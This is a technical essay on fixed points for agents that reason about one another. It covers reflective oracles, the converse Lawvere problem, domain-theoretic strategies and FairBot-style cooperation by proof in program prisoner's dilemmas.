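The correspondence also works in the other direction, for a finite set of queries whose programs consult the oracle only about queries in the set. Each query (M, p) becomes a player who chooses between a fixed payoff of p and a payoff that averages P(M). Other players copy these choices to simulate repeated, independent calls to the oracle. With n queries and at most B calls per program, the game has n(2B + 1) players, so the contrarian program needs three. Any method for finding Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers to these queries.

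These agents follow causal decision theory, which evaluates an action by its effects. Each agent needs a version of the world program with its own action left blank, so that it can fill in each possible action and compare the results. The agent takes the $10 in Demski and Garrabrant's problem because it compares the payoffs directly and does not search for proofs about what it will do.

But the oracle does not determine where the gap goes. If the world contains another copy of the agent, someone has to decide whether the copy's action should change when the agent's does. Fallenstein and colleagues change only the agent's own action, so two copies of their agent defect in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does better by defecting whatever the other does but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The theory treats the players as ordinary programs, but it still relies on a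 boundary between an agent's action and everything else.

### Many reflective oracles

The definition doesn't favor any of the three equilibria for Ann and Bob, so the choice of oracle determines the equilibrium. Wyeth and colleagues describe the oracle as picking out a fixed point that all the players know. Ann and Bob therefore don't have to solve the coordination problem themselves, but this doesn't explain how real drivers without a shared oracle would reach the same equilibrium.

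A single program can also leave the oracle's answer undetermined. Let C be a program that queries the oracle about whether C outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the oracle's answer. A reflective oracle can answer 1 to this query with probability 0, one half or 1, but with no other probability. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* points out that the set of reflective oracles is therefore not convex, and that there is in general no continuous way to choose an oracle as the programs vary. This makes it harder to analyze how a change in an agent's policy affects the outcome.

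The post instead considers a probability distribution over oracles, in which each answer must be correct conditional on the oracle giving it. These distributions do form a convex set, and they correspond to correlated equilibria, in which players can use a shared random signal. For instance, a fair coin could decide which driver gets the coast, giving each an average of 5/8. The construction requires that no query depend on its own answer, so it excludes the contrarian program.

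A program can also copy another program's output probability exactly. *Reflective variants of Solomonoff induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) gives a method based on the binary search. At each step, the copying program tosses a fair coin. On heads it outputs the oracle's answer for the current threshold, and on tails it uses an answer from the oracle to move to the next threshold. If the other program outputs 1 with probability 0.8, the answers at thresholds 1/2, 3/4, 7/8 and 13/16 are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The copying program outputs these answers with probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16, and its total probability of outputting 1 approaches 0.8 as further steps are included.

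If two agents in a prisoner's dilemma each copy the other's probability of cooperating, a reflective oracle can consistently assign them any shared probability. Garrabrant (2017), in *Cooperative Oracles*, proposed choosing an oracle that leads them to cooperate fully. The natural requirement is Pareto optimality, meaning that no other option would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. This requirement rules out nothing if it covers all programs, because for every program with some goal there is another with the opposite goal. Garrabrant therefore applied it only to the players on whom the computation depends, which excludes a bystander program that prefers both agents to defect.

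### Computing the answers

No program can compute a reflective oracle. Suppose a program could calculate the oracle's answer probabilities to within 1/3. A second program could then use it to estimate the probability that the oracle answers yes when asked whether the second program outputs 1. The second program would output 0 if the estimate was above one half and 1 otherwise. Because this program uses no randomness, the oracle has to answer the query correctly with certainty. An estimate within 1/3 is enough to identify that answer, so the program's output would always make the answer wrong, which is a contradiction.

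Leike and colleagues prove that some reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can produce estimates that approach the oracle's answer probabilities but cannot determine how close they are. It follows that no program can use an arbitrary reflective oracle to decide which programs halt, because the random answers give too little information.

One way to make an oracle computable is to require correct answers only about programs that finish within a time limit. A limit that grows with the program's input does not work. A program can simulate a computation for n steps and, if the computation has not finished, query the oracle about what the same program would do with 2ⁿ in place of n. The program itself does little work, since 2ⁿ has only about n binary digits. But each call allows the next program exponentially more time, so the chain eventually reaches the end of any computation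 that stops. A correct oracle would therefore have to determine the outcome of every such computation.

The time limit must not increase along a chain of calls. With a fixed limit of C steps, a program can write queries of at most about C symbols, so only finitely many queries matter, and solving a finite game gives the answers. The programs that use this oracle cannot compute its answers within their own time limit, because the contrarian argument would apply again. But they can use it to carry out computations much longer than C steps. A program does a few steps, then puts the intermediate state into a query about the program that does the next few. The limit then restricts how much memory the computation uses, but not how long it takes.

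A computer without a reflective oracle has to predict other programs by calculation, and may run out of time. Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor note that the real world contains no reflective oracles, so real predictors will be uncertain even about mathematical facts relevant to one another's behavior.

### Random answers and missing answers

Scott's domains and reflective oracles both provide a consistent value for the contrarian program, but different ones.

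| Program | Least fixed point in {⊥, 0, 1} | Probability of 1 according to a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs the opposite of its prediction | ⊥ | ½ |
| Outputs its prediction | ⊥ | 0, ½ or 1 |
| Runs forever without a prediction | ⊥ | anything from 0 to 1 |

Scott's answers are deterministic but may be missing. A reflective oracle always answers, so the contrarian program produces an output, though a random one. This suits an agent that has to act by a deadline. It also means a driver can't react to the absence of a forecast, because there always is one.

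The drawback is that some of an oracle's answers describe outputs that never occur. In Scott's domain, a value of 0 or 1 always correctly describes what the program does. But an oracle gives a definite cutoff even for a program that runs forever, and an agent cannot in general tell such a cutoff from a program's actual output probability.

Scott's order also picks out a least fixed point. The probabilities 0, ½ and 1 are not ordered by information in this way, so there is no least oracle to choose.

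D∞ has an element for every Scott-continuous function on it, whereas only countably many programs can use a reflective oracle. These programs cannot implement every continuous policy with outputs in [0,1], because there are uncountably many such policies, even if each responds only to another agent's probability of taking the coast. Covering them all requires a larger space of agents, which is the subject of a later theorem by Sam Eisenstat.

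## Can a space of agents contain every continuous policy? 2017–2020

The programs that can use a reflective oracle are too few to implement every continuous policy with outputs in [0,1]. In *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* (2017), Garrabrant asked whether any collection of agents, programs or not, could be rich enough. Formally, the question is whether there is a topological space X with a continuous surjection from X to [X → [0,1]], the space of continuous functions from X to [0,1]. A topological space is a set with just enough structure to determine which functions on it are continuous. It has a notion of closeness but need not have numerical distances.

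### Agents that observe one another

Garrabrant starts with an agent that has two possible actions, such as taking the coast or the highway. The agent may randomize, so its output is a number in [0,1], the probability that it takes the coast. If its possible observations form a space Y, its policy is a function from Y to [0,1]. Now suppose the agent observes one other agent and nothing else. Then Y is the space of agents X, and a map f from X to [X → [0,1]] gives each agent's policy. As before, f(a)(b) describes what agent a does when it faces agent b, but it is now the probability that a takes the coast.

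Garrabrant wants f to be continuous so that a small change in an agent makes only a small change in its policy. Then if an agent b responds continuously to the policy of an agent a, b also responds continuously to a itself, so b's behavior is an admissible policy. He wants f to be a surjection so that every continuous policy belongs to some agent.

One can also state the question without a topology on the policies. With h(a, b) defined as f(a)(b), the task is to find a space X of agents and a continuous function h from pairs of agents to [0,1] such that, for every continuous function g from X to [0,1], some agent x satisfies g(b) = h(x, b) for every b.

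The usual diagonal argument against such a table needs a continuous function t from [0,1] to itself with no fixed point, and no such function exists. L. E. J. Brouwer proved that every continuous function from a solid ball to itself has a fixed point, in any finite number of dimensions. In one dimension the ball is an interval, and Simon's pencil shows why the theorem holds. An agent can therefore have the policy "do the opposite of what b does against itself", which responds to b with 1 − f(b)(b), as long as it takes the coast with probability one half against itself.

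Garrabrant and his colleagues called this the converse Lawvere problem. Lawvere showed that a surjection guarantees fixed points. Here the fixed points are known to exist, and the question is whether there is a surjection. Soto-Andrade and Varela had already listed the case of [0,1] as unsolved. Scott's domains do not settle it, because every continuous function from a domain with a bottom element to [0,1] with its usual topology is constant.

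A positive answer would also connect two groups of theorems. Lawvere's theorem underlies the results of Cantor, Gödel and Löb, while Brouwer's theorem and its generalizations, such as Kakutani's, are used to prove that Nash equilibria and reflective oracles exist. With a suitable X, Brouwer's theorem for the interval would follow directly from Lawvere's.

### An agent that copies every opponent

In *The Ubiquitous Converse Lawvere Problem* (2017), Garrabrant asked the stronger question of whether some space X has a ubiquitous function from X to [X → [0,1]]. A continuous function f from X to Y is *ubiquitous* if, for every continuous function g from X to Y, there is a point x with f(x) = g(x). Every ubiquitous function is a surjection, because g can be constant at any point of Y, and f must then take that value somewhere.

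The motivation is a prisoner's dilemma between agents that can inspect each other, where f(a)(b) is the probability that a cooperates with b. If f is a surjection, then for each agent a there is an agent a′ that treats every opponent b as b treats a:

f(a′)(b) = f(b)(a).

For a fixed a, the right-hand side is a continuous function of b, so it is the policy of some agent a′. But a′ copies how b treats a, which may differ from how b treats a′. A true copying agent, or FairBot, needs a′ and a to be the same agent.

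Ubiquity supplies one. For each agent a, let g(a) be the policy that responds to b with f(b)(a). This policy depends continuously on a, so g is a continuous function from X to [X → [0,1]]. Since f is ubiquitous, there is an agent x with f(x) = g(x). For every agent b, then,

f(x)(b) = g(x)(b) = f(b)(x),

and x cooperates with each opponent exactly as often as that opponent cooperates with x.

The same proof with 1 − f(b)(a) in place of f(b)(a) gives a contrarian agent u. When x meets u, x copies u, so they cooperate with equal probability. But u does the opposite of x, so their probabilities add up to 1. Both therefore cooperate with probability one half. If every agent had to cooperate or defect with certainty, x and u could not both exist.

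Ubiquity resembles Kleene's recursion theorem, with agents in place of programs. For any continuous way of assigning policies to agents, some agent already has the policy assigned to it. A surjection ensures that every policy has an agent, and ubiquity also allows an agent's policy to refer to the agent itself.

### Circles, bit strings and continuous choices

No space X would work if the outputs formed a circle instead of an interval, because rotating a circle leaves no point fixed, so Lawvere's theorem rules out the surjection. Garrabrant recommends this as a quick check on proposed solutions, because a construction that would work equally well for a circle must contain a mistake.

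Spaces of infinite bit strings fail for a different reason. Suppose each agent is an infinite string of bits, and two agents are close if their strings agree on a long run of initial bits. The value f(a)(a) depends continuously on a, so one can divide the strings into two parts, L and H, such that L contains every agent with f(a)(a) ≤ 1/3, H contains every agent with f(a)(a) ≥ 2/3, and no string in either part is a limit of strings in the other. The policy that outputs 1 for opponents in L and 0 for opponents in H is therefore continuous. Suppose an agent x had this policy. If x were in L, f(x)(x) would be 1, which would put x in H. If x were in H, f(x)(x) would be 0, which would put x in L. So no agent has this policy, and a solution needs a space that can't be divided this way.

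Garrabrant had originally asked for an isomorphism between X and [X → [0,1]], which for topological spaces means a one-to-one correspondence that is continuous in both directions. Sam Eisenstat showed this is impossible. Suppose f has a continuous inverse s. Take any continuous function t from [0,1] to itself, and let p be the policy p(a) = t(f(a)(a)) from Lawvere's proof. The agent s(p) has this policy, and p(s(p)) is a fixed point of t. Each step depends continuously on t, so a small change in t would change this fixed point only slightly.

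However, no method of choosing fixed points can be continuous. A family of functions used for a related purpose in *The Countable Reals* (Bauer and Hanson, 2024) shows why. Let t(y) be y + c, with negative values replaced by 0 and values above 1 replaced by 1.

| c | Fixed points of t |
|---|---|
| −0.01 | only 0 |
| 0 | every number from 0 to 1 |
| 0.01 | only 1 |

The same holds for any positive or negative c closer to 0. As c increases through 0, the chosen fixed point has to jump from 0 to 1, however gradually the function changes.

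Eisenstat's argument uses s only to choose an agent for each policy, so it also excludes spaces in which [X → [0,1]] is a retract of X. A solution would need to have an agent for every policy, but could not have a continuous way to choose that agent.

### Agents with finitely many parameters

Stuart Armstrong at first thought that the real line with the whole numbers removed might work. In January 2019 he proved that neither it nor any other space in a large class is a solution. His theorem applies to any space that consists of countably many compact pieces and whose limits can be described using sequences. This includes every manifold (a space that looks like ordinary n-dimensional space near each point) and any countable union of manifolds inside a space with distances. Agents form a space of this kind if a finite number of real-valued settings describes each one, even if that number differs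 between agents.

If no agent in X is a limit of others, every function on X is continuous, and Cantor's theorem rules out a surjection. Otherwise, some sequence of agents y₁, y₂, y₃, … approaches an agent y∞. A continuous response to these agents is a sequence of numbers that converges to the response to y∞. Tietze's extension theorem extends any such sequence to a continuous policy on all of X. The theorem requires an extra condition on X, which Armstrong shows how to remove. If X covered every continuous policy, it would therefore cover every convergent sequence of responses.

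By Ascoli's theorem, all the responses from a compact piece of X converge at a common rate. For any margin of error, there is a point in the sequence of agents after which they are all within that margin of their limits. Armstrong completes the proof with the Baire category theorem, but we can also construct a missing sequence of responses directly. For each i, we choose an agent beyond the point where all responses from the piece numbered i are within 1/(2i) of their limits, moving further along the sequence each time. The response to this agent is 1/i, and the response to every agent not chosen is 0. These responses converge to 0, but no piece contains them, because at the agent chosen for the piece numbered i they are 1/i from their limit, and that piece allows at most 1/(2i).

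David Simmons argued in the discussion of *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* that Garrabrant should have asked about uniform continuity. Uniform continuity requires a single standard across the whole space for how close two inputs must be to give similar outputs, while ordinary continuity lets that standard vary from one part of the space to another. An agent needs a uniformly continuous policy if it has to calculate its output to a given precision with a fixed amount of effort, whatever it observes.

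Simmons proved that the answer is no for every space with distances if continuity is replaced by uniform continuity. For example, let X be the interval [0,1], and suppose that the outputs of h never change by more than three times the distance between its inputs. The square root function is uniformly continuous, but it rises by 0.1 between 0 and 0.01, where h can change by at most 0.03, so it is not a row of h. In the general proof, Simmons finds pairs of agents that are closer and closer together, then builds a policy that changes more between the agents in each pair than h can. If there are no such pairs, all agents are at least some fixed distance apart, so every policy is uniformly continuous and Cantor's theorem applies.

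Other participants found mistakes in Simmons's first proof, which concerned functions that are uniformly continuous on bounded sets. The proof did not cover the case where the pairs lie further and further out, so that no bounded set contains enough of them. Simmons corrected this. His method also rules out ordinary continuous solutions on any complete metric space that has a countable dense subset and a compact region around each point. Armstrong's theorem covers these spaces too.

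A more basic objection was that uniform continuity does not match what agents can compute. A constant function is uniformly continuous even if its value is a number that no program can compute. The function sin(1/x) is easy to compute for x between 0 and 1, but it isn't uniformly continuous there because it oscillates faster and faster near 0. Ordinary continuity matches computability more closely, since every computable function is continuous and every continuous function is computable with some oracle.

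### McCallum's preprint

Rupert McCallum initially claimed to have found a space that answers Garrabrant's question, but Alex Mennen pointed out a problem. McCallum (2020) then argued that the standard axioms of set theory (ZFC) imply that no such space exists. He requires only that [X → [0,1]] have a topology suitable for a function space.

McCallum's argument starts from the fact that Lawvere's proof is constructive and Brouwer's theorem is not. If a surjection let Lawvere's proof establish Brouwer's theorem, the surjection would have to contain all the non-constructive information. McCallum considers a restricted model of mathematics with fewer real numbers than usual. He argues that the surjection would give some continuous function a fixed point inside this model, although the function has none there.

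This step looks doubtful for the interval. *On the (in)equivalence of Brouwer's fixed point theorem and Sperner's lemma* (2025) notes that RCA₀, a weak set of axioms that roughly corresponds to computable mathematics, proves Brouwer's theorem for the interval but not for the square. So any model of RCA₀ that contains a continuous function from the interval to itself also contains a fixed point of that function. The proof repeatedly halves the interval, each time keeping a half on which the function's graph crosses the diagonal. Either some midpoint is a fixed point, or the halving computes one to any precision.

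In two dimensions, by contrast, some computable functions move every computable point. *Constructive equivalence between Brouwer's fixed-point theorem and weak König's lemma* (2026) credits V. P. Orevkov with the original construction and relates the one-dimensional theorem to a more limited principle. McCallum's argument may therefore apply to agents whose outputs are points in a square, but Garrabrant's question concerns a single probability.

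By late 2026, nobody appears to have published a confirmation or refutation of McCallum's proof, or a newer solution. Higuchi describes the preprint's setting but does not reproduce its proofs. The topological question is best regarded as open, though any solution must lie outside the classes of spaces that Armstrong's theorem and the bit-string argument rule out.

McCallum also proposed a version with two topologies on the same set of agents. Each agent is a string of bits with one place for every countable ordinal, so the string continues past places 0, 1, 2, … to ω, ω + 1 and beyond. In the topology used when agents respond, two agents are close if they agree on a long initial part of their strings, which may be infinite. This topology is finer, and so makes more functions continuous, than the one used when agents are observed, where closeness only requires agreement in a suitable finite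 set of places. McCallum obtains a continuous surjection from the agents with the finer topology to the policies that are continuous in the coarser one. One way to build such a map is to encode each agent's policy in places 0, 1, 2, … of its string, which have enough room because each of these policies depends on only countably many of the opponent's bits.

Lawvere's proof requires more than this surjection. The policy p(a) = t(f(a)(a)) uses a as both the agent that responds and the agent it observes. This policy is continuous in the finer topology but may not be in the coarser one. If it isn't, there may be no agent that has it. Higuchi therefore adds a condition, which implies that f(a)(a) is also continuous in the coarser topology. The strings just described cannot meet this condition, because if f(a)(a) were continuous in the coarser topology, one could divide the agents into L and H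 as before and define a continuous policy that no agent has. Lawvere's method therefore does not yield Brouwer's theorem from this pair of topologies.

The space of strings is also very large, with more agents than there are countable ordinals. In *Scott Garrabrant's problem on recovering Brouwer as a corollary of Lawvere*, McCallum sketches smaller spaces that cover only policies of limited complexity. One covers every policy computable in polynomial time, but its map from agents to policies is not itself computable in polynomial time. McCallum guessed that its strings could be short, perhaps of length ω². Mennen proved in reply that they must be as long as the first ordinal that no program can describe, so restricting the policies to polynomial time makes the strings no shorter than restricting them to computable policies would.

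### Programs with a reflective oracle

In November 2017, Eisenstat answered a version of the question with computability in place of continuity. The agents in *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* are programs, numbered 0, 1, 2, …, that can consult a reflective oracle O about one another's output probabilities. A function g from the natural numbers to [0,1] is O-computable if one of these programs, given any n, is certain to stop and outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 otherwise. Eisenstat proved that there is an O-computable table f(i)(n) whose rows include every O-computable function.

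Many programs do not always stop, and without an oracle no computable table can list exactly the functions computed by the programs that always stop. Eisenstat's totalizing lemma avoids this problem with a computable procedure τ that turns any program i into a program τ(i) that is certain to stop. On each input, τ(i) is at least as likely as i to output 0, and at least as likely as i to output 1.

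The new program is essentially the one Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used to copy another program's output probability. It does a binary search for the probability that i outputs 1. After each of the oracle's answers, it tosses a fair coin to decide whether to output that answer or continue searching.

The program in the earlier example outputs 1 with probability 0.2, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle may give either answer at thresholds between 0.2 and 0.5, so the search could begin as follows.

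| Threshold | Oracle's answer | Remaining interval | Probability of having output 1 | Probability of having output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0 | 0 to ½ | 0 | ½ |
| ¼ | 1 | ¼ to ½ | ¼ | ½ |
| ⅜ | 0 | ¼ to ⅜ | ¼ | ⅝ |

After each round, the probability that τ(i) has output 1 equals the lower end of the interval, and the probability that it has output 0 equals 1 minus the upper end. The interval shrinks to a point that must lie between 0.2 and 0.5, because the oracle's answers never lead the search away from that range. So the new program outputs 1 with probability at least 0.2 and 0 with probability at least 0.5, and divides the remaining 0.3 between the two outputs. The program is certain to stop, since each round ends the search with probability one half.

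To prove the theorem, let f(i)(n) be the probability that τ(i) outputs 1 on input n. If program i computes g, it outputs 1 with probability g(n) and 0 with probability 1 − g(n). The program τ(i) outputs each value with at least the same probability as i. Since i's two probabilities add up to 1, τ(i)'s must equal them, and so f(i)(n) = g(n).

The table is also ubiquitous among O-computable functions. Let e be any O-computable way of assigning a policy e(i) to each program i. A computable procedure turns i into a program s(i) that carries out the policy e(i). By the recursion theorem, some program i behaves exactly like s(i). Since s(i) always stops, so does i, and τ leaves its output probabilities unchanged. Hence f(i) = e(i).

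Choosing e(i)(j) = f(j)(i) gives a program that cooperates with every opponent exactly as often as the opponent cooperates with it. When the program meets a copy of itself, any probability of cooperation satisfies this equation, and the oracle determines which one occurs.

Eisenstat says that the topological question remains open but considers his version equally satisfactory for studying agents that reason about one another. Garrabrant had similarly suggested the month before that reflective oracles might have all the benefits of a ubiquitous space except its simplicity.

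A reader of *Reflective oracles as a solution to the converse Lawvere problem* objected to the name, because specialists in computability already call this the universal machine property. Eisenstat agreed that it was the same property. The oracle guarantees that f stops, whereas an ordinary universal machine may never stop.

### Brouwer's theorem from Lawvere's

Eisenstat used his theorem to derive Brouwer's theorem in any number of dimensions. Let h be a continuous function from the m-dimensional cube to itself. An ordinary oracle with definite answers can store enough information to compute h. For every coordinate of h, every box with rational corners and every interval with rational endpoints, it records whether that coordinate stays within the interval throughout the box.

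To compute that coordinate at a point, a program searches at each stage through smaller and smaller boxes around the point, until one is small enough to show that the value is in the lower two-thirds of the current interval or in the upper two-thirds. These ranges overlap, so the search always succeeds. If the program used halves, it might search forever when the value was exactly the midpoint, because the function's values on every box could extend to both sides. As the interval shrinks, the program outputs 0 or 1 with probabilities that match the coordinate's value, much as in the totalizing lemma.

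The next step is to take a reflective oracle for programs that can also consult this stored information. Because a list of m programs can have a single code number, the theorem also provides a table f whose entries are points of the cube. Define

g(n) = h(f(n)(n)).

This function is computable with the oracle, so g = f(i) for some i. Then g(i) = h(f(i)(i)) = h(g(i)), so g(i) is a fixed point of h.

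Eisenstat acknowledges that the proof is circular, because the existence of reflective oracles depends on Kakutani's theorem, which generalizes Brouwer's. The derivation still shows how the two kinds of fixed-point theorem can be combined. Kakutani's theorem gives an oracle that is consistent about every program at once, and Lawvere's argument then gives the fixed point of a particular function.

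Lawvere's own theorem concerns categories, and Eisenstat left finding a cartesian closed category that fits his version to future work. Bauer and Hanson later constructed a category with the required property, although they were looking for a mathematical universe with only countably many real numbers. It is a topos, a cartesian closed category with enough structure to interpret ordinary mathematical statements. Inside it, the natural numbers map onto all functions from the natural numbers to [0,1]. If each number is an agent, every policy in this universe belongs to some agent, and Brouwer's theorem follows from Lawvere's. Rotations still rule out a similar result for the circle.

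The construction depends on a sequence of numbers between 0 and 1 that Joseph Miller discovered. If program number n takes the sequence as input and calculates a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on how the input represents the sequence's entries, then that number is entry n of the sequence. A program written to calculate a number missing from the sequence therefore either calculates one of the sequence's entries or gives different results for different representations.

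The proof that Miller's sequence exists uses a generalization of Kakutani's theorem, so this construction also needs a theorem like Brouwer's before it can use Lawvere's argument. The universe also has an unusual logic, without the law of excluded middle (that every statement is either true or false) or the axiom of countable choice. It isn't a topological space, so it does not answer Garrabrant's original question.

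### Best responses in Matching Pennies

One commenter on *Formal Open Problem in Decision Theory* doubted whether agents should have continuous policies. In Matching Pennies, suppose the player who wins when the choices match knows that the opponent plays heads with probability q. That player should choose heads if q is above one half and tails if q is below. If X contains a continuous range of opponents with different values of q, the best response jumps at one half, so no agent with a continuous policy can play perfectly against all of them.

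A continuous policy can come close to perfect play, however. Suppose an agent plays tails when q is below 0.48 and heads when q is above 0.52, and in between increases its probability of heads steadily from 0 to 1. It falls furthest short of a perfect player at q = 0.49 and q = 0.51. At 0.51 it plays heads with probability 0.75, so it wins with probability 0.75 × 0.51 + 0.25 × 0.49 = 0.505. A perfect player would win with probability 0.51, so for a prize of one dollar the agent loses half a cent on average. A narrower transition makes the loss smaller, because the agent then makes mistakes only when the two choices are even closer to equally good.

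Some policies that switch abruptly at a threshold must be missing even if continuity is not required. One example is the policy of an agent that plays heads if its opponent would play heads with probability below one half against the opponent's own copy, and tails otherwise. Against its own copy, this agent would be certain to play heads if its probability of heads was below one half, and certain to play tails if it wasn't. Both cases are contradictory, so the agent cannot belong to any space in which every agent has a definite probability of playing heads against every agent, including its own copy.

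In Eisenstat's version, a program can play Matching Pennies perfectly by querying the oracle about whether q, its opponent's probability of heads, exceeds one half. The answer is unreliable only when q is exactly one half, where heads and tails are equally good. The program's policy is O-computable, but it is not a function of q alone, because the oracle may give different answers for two opponents that both play heads half the time.

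## Strategies that read one another, treated as elements of a domain

Eisenstat's programs need an oracle that no computer has. Without one, a program has to analyze its opponent's code or run it, and two programs that run each other may never finish. Domain theory can represent this nontermination as ⊥.

Diffractor, a contributor to the AI Alignment Forum, proposed a pair of equations for this purpose in *A Brief Intro to Domain Theory*:

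A ≅ [B → A] ⊕ V and B ≅ [A → B] ⊕ V.

A and B are the two players' spaces of strategies, and V is {⊥, coast, highway}. The symbol ⊕ joins two domains so that they share a single ⊥. Ann's strategy is therefore ⊥, a road, or a Scott-continuous function that takes Bob's strategy as input. Scott's bilimit construction solves both equations together. It starts from a single point. The first stage after that is V, and the second has 13 elements: ⊥, the two roads and ten functions.

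Each function returns another strategy, so a player can react more than once. In each round of play, a player whose strategy is a function applies it to the other player's current strategy and adopts the result as the new strategy. A player whose strategy is a road keeps it. If a player never reaches a road, the result for that player is ⊥.

For example, suppose Ann wants to avoid Bob. The function f turns "coast" into "highway" and "highway" into "coast", and returns ⊥ for everything else. Bob's strategy is a function that returns "coast" whatever Ann's strategy is. If Ann plays f, she gets ⊥, because Bob's strategy is still a function when she reads it. She does better with a function that always returns f. After the first round, Bob's strategy is "coast" and Ann's is f. In the second round, she applies f to "coast" and takes the highway.

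### Copying agents and contrarians

If Ann and Bob both play copying agents, their results x and y must satisfy x = y and y = x. These equations hold if both take the coast or both take the highway, but play produces the least solution, x = y = ⊥.

| Ann | Bob | Result of play | Pairs of roads that satisfy both rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying agent | Always takes the coast | coast, coast | coast, coast |
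| Contrarian | Always takes the coast | highway, coast | highway, coast |
| Copying agent | Copying agent | ⊥, ⊥ | both on the coast, or both on the highway |
| Contrarian | Contrarian | ⊥, ⊥ | one on each road, either way round |
| Copying agent | Contrarian | ⊥, ⊥ | none |

In the last row no pair of roads is possible, so ⊥ is the only consistent result. In each of the two rows above it, two pairs are possible, and the strategies don't determine which one results. In all three rows the domain assigns ⊥, and a program that ran its opponent would loop.

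Programmers can write such strategies directly, using types called hyperfunctions. A hyperfunction from X to Y takes a hyperfunction from Y to X and returns an element of Y:

H(X, Y) ≅ [H(Y, X) → Y].

With A = H(X, Y) and B = H(Y, X), this gives A ≅ [B → Y] and B ≅ [A → X], a version of the strategy equations in which each player reacts only once. In the programming language Haskell, the type and two examples are

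```
newtype Hyp x y = Hyp { against :: Hyp y x -> y }

copier   = Hyp (\other -> other `against` copier)
writer d = Hyp (\other -> d : (other `against` writer d))
```

The first example, a copying agent, never produces anything when run against itself. The second, `writer d`, writes the letter d and then whatever its opponent writes. Running `writer 'c'` against `writer 'h'` produces the endless log chchch…, one letter at a time. These two also consult each other forever, but each writes a letter first.

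`copier` is defined in terms of itself, but forbidding such definitions would not prevent these loops. Grodin uses the type C to write a loop that relies only on self-application, like (λx.xx)(λx.xx).

### Cooperation by proof

In a prisoner's dilemma between programs that can read each other's code, the simplest way to achieve cooperation is to submit a program that cooperates if its opponent's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Two copies of this program cooperate without running each other, and neither programmer can gain by submitting a different one. But an extra space in one copy is enough to make both defect, as Caspar Oesterheld points out in AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (2026).

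In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) study FairBot, a program whose choice depends on what its opponent does rather than on how the opponent's code is written. FairBot looks for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard theory of the natural numbers, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if there is a proof and defects otherwise.

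Two FairBots cooperate, even though two copying agents get stuck. Let P be the statement that both FairBots cooperate. If P has a proof, then each FairBot has a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate and P is true. Peano arithmetic can carry out this reasoning, so it proves "if P has a proof, then P". Löb's theorem then implies that P has a proof, so both FairBots cooperate. Vladimir Slepnev first found this argument.

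Mutual defection would be just as consistent with copying as mutual cooperation. FairBot's definition selects cooperation because FairBot needs a proof to cooperate but not to defect. Oesterheld notes in the AXRP interview that the argument doesn't use the payoffs. If two programs each defect when they can prove that the other defects, and cooperate otherwise, the same argument makes both defect.

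FairBot does not always copy its opponent. A contrarian program defects if Peano arithmetic proves that its opponent cooperates, and cooperates otherwise. To prove that the contrarian cooperates with FairBot, Peano arithmetic would have to prove that "FairBot cooperates" has no proof. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so Peano arithmetic would thereby prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. FairBot therefore finds no proof and defects. Since FairBot defects, a theory that proves only truths cannot prove that it cooperates, so the contrarian cooperates. Both programs take a definite action where the strategy domain gives ⊥, but only because FairBot defects against an opponent that cooperates.

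FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates unconditionally, although it could defect without being punished. Barasz and colleagues' PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof, which may assume that Peano arithmetic is consistent, that its opponent defects against a program that always defects. Without that assumption, PrudentBot could not prove that FairBot ever defects, because if Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, FairBot would find a proof that any opponent cooperates.

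As defined, FairBot is not a program, since no program can decide in general whether a statement has a proof. A real version has to limit the length of the proofs it searches. Andrew Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for such limited searches, and two FairBots with different limits still cooperate if both limits are high enough. If the search ends without finding a proof, the program can act on that result.

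### Delays and deadlines

Guarded recursion, another way to define things in terms of themselves, marks every such delay explicitly. The notation ▷X means an X that becomes available one step later. The fixed-point rule turns any function from ▷X to X into an element of X. Löb's theorem has much the same form, with "P has a proof" in place of ▷X and P in place of X.

The equation for agents becomes A ≅ [▷A → X]. The first n + 1 steps of a policy may depend only on the first n steps of the opponent's policy, so one can build the solution step by step without ordering anything by information. The solution is also unique, because two solutions that agree for n steps must agree for n + 1. Unlike the copying agent, the two programs that write a log satisfy this kind of condition, since each writes a letter before consulting the other.

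A copying agent can satisfy it if each output is either a road or an instruction to wait one step and look again. The agent waits a step and then does what its opponent does. Two such agents wait forever, but at every step another agent can respond to how long they have waited so far, for instance by taking the coast road after five steps. A Scott-continuous strategy cannot respond to ⊥ in this way. The drawback is that two programs that reach the same road at different speeds count as different.

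An agent that has to act by a deadline needs some rule for ⊥ (nontermination). *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) assumes that programs always stop or that failing to stop counts as a default action, such as defecting. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) leaves the payoffs undefined when programs don't stop. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot?* suggests letting the software that runs the game choose either action.

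Assigning a default action to ⊥ can produce results that contradict the strategies. For example, if ⊥ counts as defecting, a copying agent and a contrarian that play each other both defect, but the contrarian should cooperate with an opponent that defects. The strategies also can't take the default into account, because they must be continuous.

Alternatively, each program can set its own time limit. *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes a program that runs its opponent for up to a second and copies the result, or defects if the opponent hasn't finished by then. Such a program may defect against an opponent that would cooperate but takes more than a second to simulate.

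### Why ordinary probabilities do not fit

Random outputs gave contrarians a consistent value in the case of reflective oracles. Replacing V with the interval [0,1] would allow random outputs here too, but every continuous function from a domain with a least element to [0,1] in its usual topology is constant. The same fact kept Scott's domains from settling Garrabrant's question.

The proof uses the fact that an open set in a domain contains everything above each of its members. Suppose f is continuous and f(x) differs from f(⊥) for some x. Some open interval U contains f(⊥) but not f(x). The elements that f sends into U form an open set containing ⊥, so this set also contains x, which is above ⊥. Then f(x) is in U, which is a contradiction.

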